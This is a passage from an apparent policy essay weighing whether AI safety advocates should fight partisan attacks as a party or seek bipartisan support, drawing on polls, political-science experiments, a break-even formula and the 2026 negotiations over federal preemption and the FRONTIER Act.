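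Advocates of partisan mobilization can reply that they lack attention rather than agreement. In NBC's exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. A party can turn a mild preference into a demand that its legislators are afraid to ignore. A contributor to an online forum discussion among people concerned about AI similarly argued that proposals both parties like are easier to accept but also easier to ignore, and that much major policy has come from partisan efforts. A party with a majority can pass laws, and a party without one can still win small administrative changes. Donors can carry on outside government, as they have on abortion and the environment. The contributor preferred neutrality, all else being equal, but did not think it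 mattered enough to justify holding back from pushing for policies.

The forum argument shows that partisanship has uses, but an issue can get attention without a party's backing. The campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws drew plenty of attention in 2025, and its best-known champions were Republicans.

Party labels may also hinder persuasion less than advocates fear. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. Knowing the leader's position affected people's opinions but did not make the messages any less persuasive. A Republican who has heard Trump call AI risk a hoax may therefore still respond to evidence. This supports both sides of the argument,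 because it suggests that a partisan fight wouldn't make Republicans unreachable and that advocates have no need to give up on them now. The experiment tested only the effect of hearing from people's own leaders, so it can't show how Republicans would treat an argument from someone they knew to be campaigning for Democrats.

### Whether division helps the people blocking rules

A bill's opponents can gain from a party split because they need to stop the bill at only one step. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) points to a less obvious drawback. It describes AI policy as "negatively polarizing" between people who want to speed AI up and people who put safety first. It argues that each camp watches the other so closely that both overlook the defenders of the status quo, who usually drive politics. For example, safety advocates worry about the industry's super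 PACs, while their opponents worry about California's fairly mild transparency law. These camps aren't parties, but advocates focused on fighting Republicans could similarly miss a Democratic committee chair quietly delaying a bill.

The fact that opponents want safety advocates to respond in kind is, by itself, a weak reason not to, because opponents can misjudge what helps them. Leading the Future's attacks on Alex Bores, for example, may have made him a serious candidate. Companies that want preemption also need Democratic votes, so not everyone who resists strict rules gains from a party split. Leicht argued in *The Devil You Know* (2025) that a deepening fight would hurt the tech right too, because it would spend scarce political resources on opponents who were not its main threat.

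Leicht nevertheless advised safety advocates against trying to drive the tech right from power. He expected its replacements to be populists who understood the technology less well, though he conceded that advocates who want slower deployment might prefer them. He also thought advocates benefited from the disagreement between Trump's technology advisers and Republican populists in Congress, because outsiders could work with one group to slow the other. Advocates could lose this advantage by responding in kind. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who has proposed making AI developers liable for harm, can attack Sacks's policies as a conservative. He would find that harder if the same criticism came mainly from a campaign to defeat Republicans.

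### Whether partisanship costs experts their credibility

Officials can't easily check whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they have to trust the people who tested it. An experiment involving the journal *Nature* suggests that an expert body can lose trust by endorsing a political candidate. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the next year Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some Americans about the endorsement and compared them with others who had not been told. Zhang reports in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) that Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' trust rose little if at all, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

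Close ties between safety advocates and a party could also make that party less persuasive. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison 2021) found that a party has less influence over its own supporters when they learn that it took a position because interest groups lobbied for it. If Democrats appeared to have adopted an AI bill to please wealthy safety donors, even Democratic voters might be less inclined to support it.

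An accusation of partisanship is easier to resist when it is false. An advocate could object that opponents will call safety experts partisan whatever they do. Anthropic stressed its agreement with the Trump administration in 2025, and Trump still called it a "radical left" company. But the accusation did not convince every Republican. Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were still negotiating over the power to block unsafe models in autumn 2026.

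Responding in kind is riskiest for people whose work depends on both parties trusting their findings, such as those who test models or investigate incidents. A campaign group that endorses candidates risks less, but its conduct can damage the testers' reputation if the group and the testers share donors or staff.

### The case for fighting as a party

Advocates of a partisan strategy can point to major laws that one party passed alone, including the Affordable Care Act, the 2017 tax cuts and the 2022 climate law. Counting every law equally understates what such efforts achieve. Curry and Lee partly answer this objection by noting that most minority-party members in at least one chamber supported 90% of the landmark laws since 2010 on a list by the political scientist David Mayhew. But a supporter of strict AI rules could reply that the exceptions were the laws a party wanted most.

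Democratic voters seem to want a fight over AI regulation. In a Demand Progress poll reported by Common Dreams in December 2025 (*Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*), 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to work to block Republican limits on state AI rules. About six in ten Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted for such limits. Semafor found that Democrats won wherever they campaigned on AI limits in the November 2025 elections, often by demanding that companies pay more for data centres' electricity. Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, accused the party's leaders of following the industry's money instead of their voters. Bores wanted AI regulation to become the party's national message, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores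 wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

This is good evidence that Democratic candidates can gain from attacking the industry, but weaker evidence that these attacks would make AI safer. Winning one district is not enough to pass a safety bill, which needs votes from legislators who represent very different places.

Restraint may also reward the attacker. If Sacks can call safety advocates a front for billionaires and lose nothing by it, he has little reason to stop. In a comment on a forum for effective altruists, Levine objected to the idea that safety advocates had started the conflict by seeking political influence. Levine argued that the idea depends on assuming that an unregulated industry is the natural state of affairs, which makes any attempt at oversight look like aggression and even a bad-faith response look justified. This is a good reason not to blame both sides equally, but it doesn't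 show that the best reply is a partisan one, because advocates can make an attack backfire in other ways. Leading the Future lost a planned $25 million gift after it attacked Bores in a Democratic primary.

Safety advocates should count the Republicans they could still lose by taking a side, because a party's few remaining supporters matter more as the party becomes more hostile. Some advocates think they have nothing left to lose because AI is already partisan. Republicans in Congress who have taken a position on AI mostly favour the technology, and Trump wrote after the midterms that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". But suppose 34 of the 44 Republican senators would oppose any safety bill and the other ten are open to one. A partisan campaign would not change those 34 votes. If it drove away seven of the ten, though, only three would be left, one short of the four Republicans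 that a bill needs.

Finally, habitually criticizing both parties equally can hide who is responsible. Writing that "politicians failed to agree" on the Utah safety bill would leave out that a House committee approved it unanimously and the White House then campaigned against it. Voters can't hold officials to account if advocates won't name them. This is a serious objection to vague, even-handed language, but advocates can address it without responding in kind. They can describe what the White House did and also mention the Republicans who wrote and supported the bill.

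### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows what the choice depends on. Suppose advocates can either work with one party until it wins full control, or seek a law that both parties support. The partisan route is the better one if

*t* × *s* × (1 − *r*) > *b*

where *t* is the chance that the party wins full control, *s* is the chance that it passes the rule once in control, *r* is the chance that a later government repeals the rule, and *b* is the chance of passing a rule with votes from both parties. If *t* is 0.25, *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.075. A cross-party route with a 10% chance of success would then be better than the partisan one, and a cross-party route with a 5% chance would be worse. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI.

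Curry and Lee's research gives a rough idea of realistic values. Control of Congress and the presidency has been split between the parties more than 70% of the time since 1980, so each party has had full control about 15% of the time on average. The chance is higher for a party that is already doing well. Parties with full control got at least some of what they wanted on 57% of their priorities, which is close to the value of *s* in the example. But they overrode the minority's opposition in only 26% of those successes, or about 15% of their priorities. The rest had support from the other party, which a partisan campaign would put at risk.

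| Assumptions | *t* | *s* | *r* | Chance of a lasting partisan law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 7.5% |
| The other party opposes the bill, and passage is as rare as in the past | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 | about 2% |
| A strong party makes the rule a priority and few want to repeal it | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.2 | about 19% |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, and the highest result is more than eight times the lowest. So the formula is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it.

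Timing is the most important thing it leaves out. Democrats can't have full control before Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a partisan law would have to wait at least two years. AI may advance a long way by then. Irwin and colleagues describe a report in which the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that increase to the use of AI in AI research. If there is a 50% chance that the most dangerous systems arrive before a partisan law could pass, the law's 7.5% chance of helping falls by half. But if the danger peaks soon after the law passes, later repeal matters less.

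Short timelines don't automatically favour a cross-party bill, because legislators can delay that too. In June 2026, House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win on one such bill, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Their reluctance would make sense if they expected to pass a stronger bill later and thought it was safe to wait.

A party that loses in Washington can still pass AI rules in the states it governs, so the partisan route can achieve something even without a federal law. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the standard that companies must meet. A cross-party federal law could even weaken protection if Republicans insisted on overriding stricter state rules in exchange for their votes. But Republicans govern Texas, and a bill in a state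 like Utah needs Republican sponsors, who might not come forward if safety advocates had sided with the Democrats.

The formula also assumes that the two laws are equally strong and that nobody repeals the cross-party one. If the partisan law would reduce risk twice as much, the original 7.5% chance would be worth as much as a 15% chance of the weaker law, and the partisan route would be better even when *b* is 10%.

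Advocates may also be able to try both routes in turn. Suppose *b* is 5% and the formula favours the partisan route. If advocates first seek a cross-party law, and turn to one party only if that fails, their total chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.075, or about 12%, compared with 7.5% if they go straight to the partisan route. This assumes that the first attempt doesn't hurt the second. The reverse order is less promising, because Republicans are unlikely to cooperate right after a campaign against them fails.

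### Leicht's case against a mass movement

A popular campaign for AI safety could recruit people from both parties, so building one isn't the same as responding in kind. Leicht opposed such a campaign anyway in September 2025, for reasons that partly overlap with the arguments against partisanship.

He expects other causes to capture such a movement. He thinks arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to attract enough members, so organizers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those members could then change the movement's goals. AI safety is poorly equipped to prevent this, because its demands have to change as the technology does and nobody can tell whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Road-safety campaigners also change their demands, such as from seat belts to speed limits, but they can track their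 progress by the number of deaths.

Leicht contrasts AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one demand but could not easily move them to another. The example is less convincing now, because many of the same voters later backed Reform UK, a party led by the Leave campaigner Nigel Farage, which campaigns mainly on immigration. A movement can survive a change of demands, though this doesn't mean the new demands will be good policy.

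Leicht's second worry is that organized support would make genuine support less believable. Legislators who receive 5,000 angry calls care less about those callers' votes than about how many other people feel the same way. If they learn that a wealthy foundation recruited the callers, they can infer little about anyone else's views, and they may start to doubt spontaneous callers as well. Sacks made this kind of argument when he attacked safety donors two months later. But he was complaining about money they had already spent, so he would probably have made the same accusation without a new movement.

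Leicht's other main concern is guilt by association. Research on protest suggests that moderate groups can benefit from radical ones, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct. Safety groups often share donors, and the public knows little about how they differ. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a case that supports Leicht. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired the campaigner John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

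A more serious incident followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Opponents could use such an attack against every safety group. But Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to less violence than one might expect. A single attack is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

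### Replies from those who want a broader movement

Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks staying out of mass politics is the greater risk. He told Transformer that Congress will act on AI in some form, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the result. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money, so they need allies who bring large numbers of people. In a 2025 Seismic poll, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, and McCoy expects protests about jobs, surveillance and children to attract far more people. Sherman describes these subjects as other routes to the same goal.

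The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* goes further and calls on campaigners to connect AI to movements against economic inequality and the power of technology companies. It targets an industry rather than a party, and right-wing populists share some of its complaints. Still, a campaign that draws most of its organizers and language from the left could unintentionally become a Democratic cause.

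Leicht and his critics both think few people will march if loss of control of AI is the only issue. The critics conclude from this that safety advocates must join other causes, and Leicht that they should not build a mass movement. He prefers small groups with a specific constituency, such as young people or artists, that can press for AI rules without claiming to speak for all of AI safety. He admitted to Transformer that he had no solution to the "huge epistemic gap" between AI insiders and everyone else.

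Events in 2026 support his warning about capture, though not completely. That spring, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* judged that safety was a junior partner in the coalition against AI, but that joining it might be the only way in. By November the coalition's clearest victories were the local votes against data centres. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* warns that such restrictions may not prevent a catastrophe, because developers can build elsewhere and better algorithms can make AI more capable without more computing power.

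Yet the same newsletter reports that newly elected progressives, such as Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, tend to favour stronger measures, including a pause on AI development. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda. Populism has therefore brought some attention to severe risks as well as to electricity bills. But the politicians who have taken up safety advocates' most ambitious demands are mostly on the Democratic left, so Republicans may come to see those demands as left-wing even if no advocate responds in kind.

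Leicht has since accepted a larger role for political money. In *The Flood*, he argues that donations can help steer fights over AI legislation away from party conflict, provided they reach candidates across the political spectrum. He warns that money given too narrowly and visibly will provoke opponents and could make candidates avoid the subject, as some did in 2026 after high-profile industry spending.

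## Ways to seek support from both parties

Members of both parties proposed AI safety bills together throughout 2026, but by early December none had become law. Safety advocates who decide not to respond to partisan attacks in kind can recruit endorsers from both parties, work on measures that few people notice, bargain with the industry's allies, stay out of unrelated disputes, and warn people about such attacks in advance. Experiments support using unexpected endorsers and early warnings, at least over short periods. The evidence for the other methods comes from the record of Congress or from analogy.

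### Endorsers people don't expect

An endorsement is more informative when it comes from someone who would usually oppose the measure. A Republican voter might think a bill to test AI models is as likely to be bad as good. If a Democratic senator who endorses 90% of good technology rules and 80% of bad ones backs the bill, the chance that it is good rises only to 53%. If the backer is a Republican who endorses 40% of good rules and 10% of bad ones, it rises to 80%. The Republican's support also makes it harder to see the bill as the Democrats' cause.

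The political scientist Adam Berinsky found a similar pattern in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), which tested corrections of the false claim that President Obama's health law would create "death panels". The correction worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who had no partisan reason to defend the law. In an earlier experiment on an energy law, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook (2014) found that party loyalty distorted people's judgement less when they were told that some members of each party supported the law, but not when they were told that both parties as a whole supported it. Most AI safety bills have a few sponsors from each party, which may be enough to reduce this distortion.

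The chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues varied a speaker's party and opinion separately and measured the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The gap was 5.3 points smaller when a chatbot from the other party agreed with participants than when one from their own party did. About 4.3 points of this came from warmer feelings towards the other party and one point from colder feelings towards their own. When a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed, the gap was 3.1 points smaller, but 2.3 of those points came from colder feelings towards that party. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying. Republican senators who defend AI rules to sceptical Republicans may meet similar dissatisfaction and make those voters like the party less, which few politicians want.

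Surprise may not explain the whole effect. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with participants also reduced the gap by 3 points, perhaps because it was instructed to stay civil, though this result disappeared among participants who had correctly identified its stance. Of the 1,983 participants, 1,627 took the follow-up survey, and only one difference remained. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own view.

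Some Republicans have backed AI safeguards despite pressure from their own side. The day after President Trump's "hoax" post in September 2026, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged their leaders to take up AI safeguards immediately (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill the White House opposed, won a June primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Republican voters evidently did not reject him for defying the White House on AI, though a single local race is weak evidence.

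Such endorsers may not win over their parties. Speaker Mike Johnson sent House members home a day early the week of the letter. In November, two Democrats and a Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. A caucus that size can write bills, but it would need many more votes to pass one.

### Lawmaking that few people notice

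Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon coined the term "Secret Congress" for bipartisan work in Congress on issues the public ignores. Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* argues that party competition takes over once an issue becomes prominent. When few voters are watching, legislators can bargain over a bill's content without handing the other party a visible win. The Week's *The Secret Congress paradox* gives the example of a 2021 law on drinking water and sewage, which passed easily while bills on voting rights, infrastructure and gun control were stalled.

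Attention may not have caused those bills to stall. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* suggests that the quiet bills may have been popular enough to pass anyway. The Week lists three stalled subjects, but within about a year of the water bill, Congress had passed bipartisan laws on two of them, infrastructure and guns, despite heavy news coverage of both. Attention seems to make a deal harder but not impossible.

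A major bill on dangerous AI models could no longer pass without public attention. By June 2026 Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought the public had "turned against AI", according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The press reported on private talks about a safety bill between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune before the senators had introduced a text, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

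Smaller measures can still advance quietly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from a package by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan cleared the House Science Committee in July. The package's rules for the most powerful models went to another committee and were still waiting for a hearing in September, but none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by then either.

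Quiet lawmaking also gives up the protection of public attention, which helped produce the 99 to 1 Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws. A lobbyist can easily remove a safety clause that the public hasn't heard of. Advocates might reasonably use quiet lawmaking to fund a testing agency, where a line in a budget is enough, and rely on public support for rules that companies will fight.

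### Trading preemption for safety rules

Many AI companies want a single national standard, and safety advocates want binding federal rules, so each side has something to offer the other. In October 2025, former Trump adviser Dean Ball published a draft bill proposing such a trade in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. Makers of widely used chatbots would have to publish how they intend the chatbots to behave, including any political bias they build in and any protections for children. In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. The federal duties would stay in force after that ban expired.

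A week later, Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* argued for a larger trade. He thought copying California's disclosure law into federal law would not persuade safety groups to accept preemption, and they would need at least light pre-release testing of models. He urged both camps to settle before the midterms because he expected voters' concern about jobs and children to push both aside. He also feared that Leading the Future would frighten congressional offices away from safety groups. That fear now looks exaggerated, since by one count the groups that wanted stronger rules outspent the industry's groups in the midterms.

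Obernolte and Trahan turned the idea into legislation. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a further revision but not its full text.

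| Version | What states would lose | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, June | Power to regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors and $100 million a year for the federal testing body, CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Power to put new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model |
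| Trahan's revision, November | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help to build new models |

The July bill goes well beyond disclosure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one.

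Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft's safety provisions the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the whole draft would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. Courts usually look at what a state law does in practice, so a ban on states "regulating development" could also strike down chatbot rules that companies can satisfy only by changing how they train a model. He expected the draft to override a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

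The July bill comes close to that trade. Existing state laws are also weaker than they look. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general plan. Illinois will require audits, but companies will choose and pay the auditors, and no state agency has clear power to set standards for them. Losing future state laws would matter more, since states have found it much easier than Congress to respond to new dangers. Fiefia, who opposes a three-year freeze on state rules, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

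Democrats rejected the June draft even with Trahan's name on it. The leaders of a House Democratic AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). One of them, Ted Lieu, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. Lieu told reporters that month that states would have to act until Congress did. Democrats had little reason to give up state powers, since states could act in the meantime and the party had a good chance of winning the House.

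Safety groups also fought the draft. According to Leicht, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that left out her safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He thinks such campaigns discourage other legislators from trying unusual compromises. However, the group leaves some room for a deal in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which accepts narrow preemption if a federal law first meets a list of minimum conditions.

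So far, holding out has improved the terms for safety advocates on paper, since each version takes less from the states. But each version also gives companies less reason to support it. Under the November version, a company would still face different rules in different states, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. The bargain may need to offer the industry something other than preemption. One candidate is in the July bill, which would let federal officials restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe only through emergency orders, with a hearing and court review. This protection would take nothing from the states, and companies may value it after June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from the public.

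Congress may not have long to reach a bipartisan deal. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected an opening to appear soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027 and to close late that year, when presidential candidates begin competing for attention. He thought Trump would sign a bipartisan law because a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance. Trump's later promise to veto legislation led by Democrats makes that less certain.

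### When a compromise no longer lowers the risk

A law can pass with votes from both parties and do very little. Under Ball's proposal, a company could publish an honest account of inadequate precautions without improving them. The June draft had a similar weakness, because it was unclear whether a developer had to act when an auditor found its precautions inadequate. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican announced in September, would ask a federal standards agency to write guidelines for AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Guidelines are useful, but a reckless company can ignore them.

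The FRONTIER Act also has a gap that could let a company with little revenue escape the act's main duties while doing some of the riskiest work. A developer must publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and has revenue above $50 million. Ball had based his own threshold on research spending alone so that it would cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence. The act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. The gap may be a drafting mistake rather than a concession, and it would be simple to fix.

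Weak laws can still be worth having. Bullock argues that the federal government needs years to build expertise in AI, so an agency with modest powers now could handle stronger ones later. Weak laws are most dangerous when a federal one replaces a stronger state law, or when legislators treat the subject as finished. Advocates can guard against both by deciding before negotiations start which provisions lower the risk. These probably include the power to stop a dangerous release but not the exact size of a fine.

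### Keeping safety groups out of other causes

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* proposes that safety organizations take no position on unrelated issues and that their public figures keep other causes to themselves. It distinguishes the politics that safety advocates can't avoid, such as limits on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or feminism. The essay gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the earth and spends her free time posting about zoning reform. People would begin to wonder how worried she really was. The essay also recommends that the movement cultivate champions on the left and the right.

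The argument is plausible, but the essay supports it with the history of climate change rather than with data on AI groups. The closest experimental evidence is the study in which Trump supporters lost trust in the journal *Nature* after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden. Endorsing a presidential candidate is a much stronger signal than an employee's post about housing, so the post probably reduces trust less.

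It is also hard to say what counts as unrelated. Leicht advises advocates to connect rules on advanced AI to subjects voters already care about, for example by adding tests for deception and flattery to a child-safety bill. Subsystem shopping, which attaches an issue to whichever policy area suits it best, is similar. A strict single-cause rule would forbid both, along with the alliances that helped defeat the moratorium. A looser rule would let a safety group support a child-safety bill for its testing clause but keep it out of disputes over abortion or school curricula.

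A safety group that never mentions a party can still be associated with one through a donor who gives that party millions. David Sacks has attacked safety groups over their donors. A commenter on the essay objected that people worried about AI had kept too far from the left and so had joined AI companies they should have opposed. The author replied that safety rules would need Republican support for years, and named Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis as Republicans already worried about AI.

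### Warning people in advance

People may resist a misleading message better if they are warned about it first. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Bolsen and Druckman tested this on American adults' opinions of two energy technologies, carbon nanotubes and hydraulic fracturing. Telling people that scientists agreed about a technology raised support for it, but the gain disappeared if people also read that politics colours scientific work and makes the evidence hard to judge. Warning people beforehand to dismiss that claim largely restored the gain. Correcting the claim afterwards was less reliable, and worked better when the researchers had encouraged people to form an accurate opinion.

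Sander van der Linden and three colleagues measured a similar effect in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), an experiment with 2,167 Americans. Learning that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised participants' estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain vanished when participants also saw a misleading petition that denied the agreement. A brief general warning preserved about 6 points of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about 13. Republicans and Democrats both benefited.

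These experiments dealt with doubt about scientific agreement, not party labels. Researchers on AI risk also disagree more than climate scientists do, so an advocate can't honestly claim a similar consensus. A warning about party labels would have to rely on other facts. An advocate could write, "You may hear that testing AI models is a Democratic idea. Republican senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe ones."

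Warning voters about attempts to politicize AI can backfire if the warning accuses someone. "The tech right is about to politicize AI" is itself a partisan message, and there is little evidence that anyone is running a deliberate campaign to divide the parties. Warnings also spread the claim they are meant to weaken, so they make little sense where few voters have heard that claim.

### From experiments to campaigns

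Most of these effects would be much smaller in a real campaign. Participants in an experiment read the message because they are paid to, and usually answer questions about it minutes later. Voters skip advertisements, forget them and hear replies from the other side. If a warning raises support by 6 points among people who see it, but only one voter in ten sees it, overall support rises by 0.6 points. If half the effect fades before a vote in Congress, the gain shrinks to 0.3 points.

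Evidence from real campaigns gives a similar reason for caution. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that advertising and personal contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in American general elections. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. AI rules may be more like ballot measures for now, while many voters still don't know their party's position.

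Kim and colleagues' results are even harder to apply, because the conversations in their study changed people's feelings about the parties but not their policy positions. A Republican who feels four points warmer towards Democrats may be no more willing to support a testing bill.

A federal safety bill may depend on four Republican senators, so advocates don't always need to persuade the public. A trusted colleague can talk to each senator many times. But none of these experiments included senators, who have to consider donors, primary challengers and the president as well as the argument.

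### Different arguments for different audiences

Republicans and Democrats can want the same AI rule for different reasons. *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that an argument about keeping nature pure largely removed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that both parties have strong reasons to defend state AI laws. A conservative might want to stop large technology companies from harming children, and a progressive might want to limit the same companies' power over workers.

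The approach looks opportunistic when the arguments contradict each other or hide what the speaker wants. If a group told Republicans that a bill would help America build AI faster than China and told Democrats that it would slow the industry down, someone would eventually compare the two messages. The advertisements against Trahan had a related problem, since viewers could not have learned from them that a safety group was attacking a bill that contained safety rules. Public First, which supports candidates in both parties, runs the same risk whenever its advertisements leave out AI.

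Advocates can make the same request of both parties but emphasize different reasons for it. For example, they could explain to a Republican audience how a testing rule would protect power stations from foreign hackers, and to a Democratic audience how it would stop companies from judging the safety of their own products. Neither argument would embarrass the speaker if the other audience heard it.
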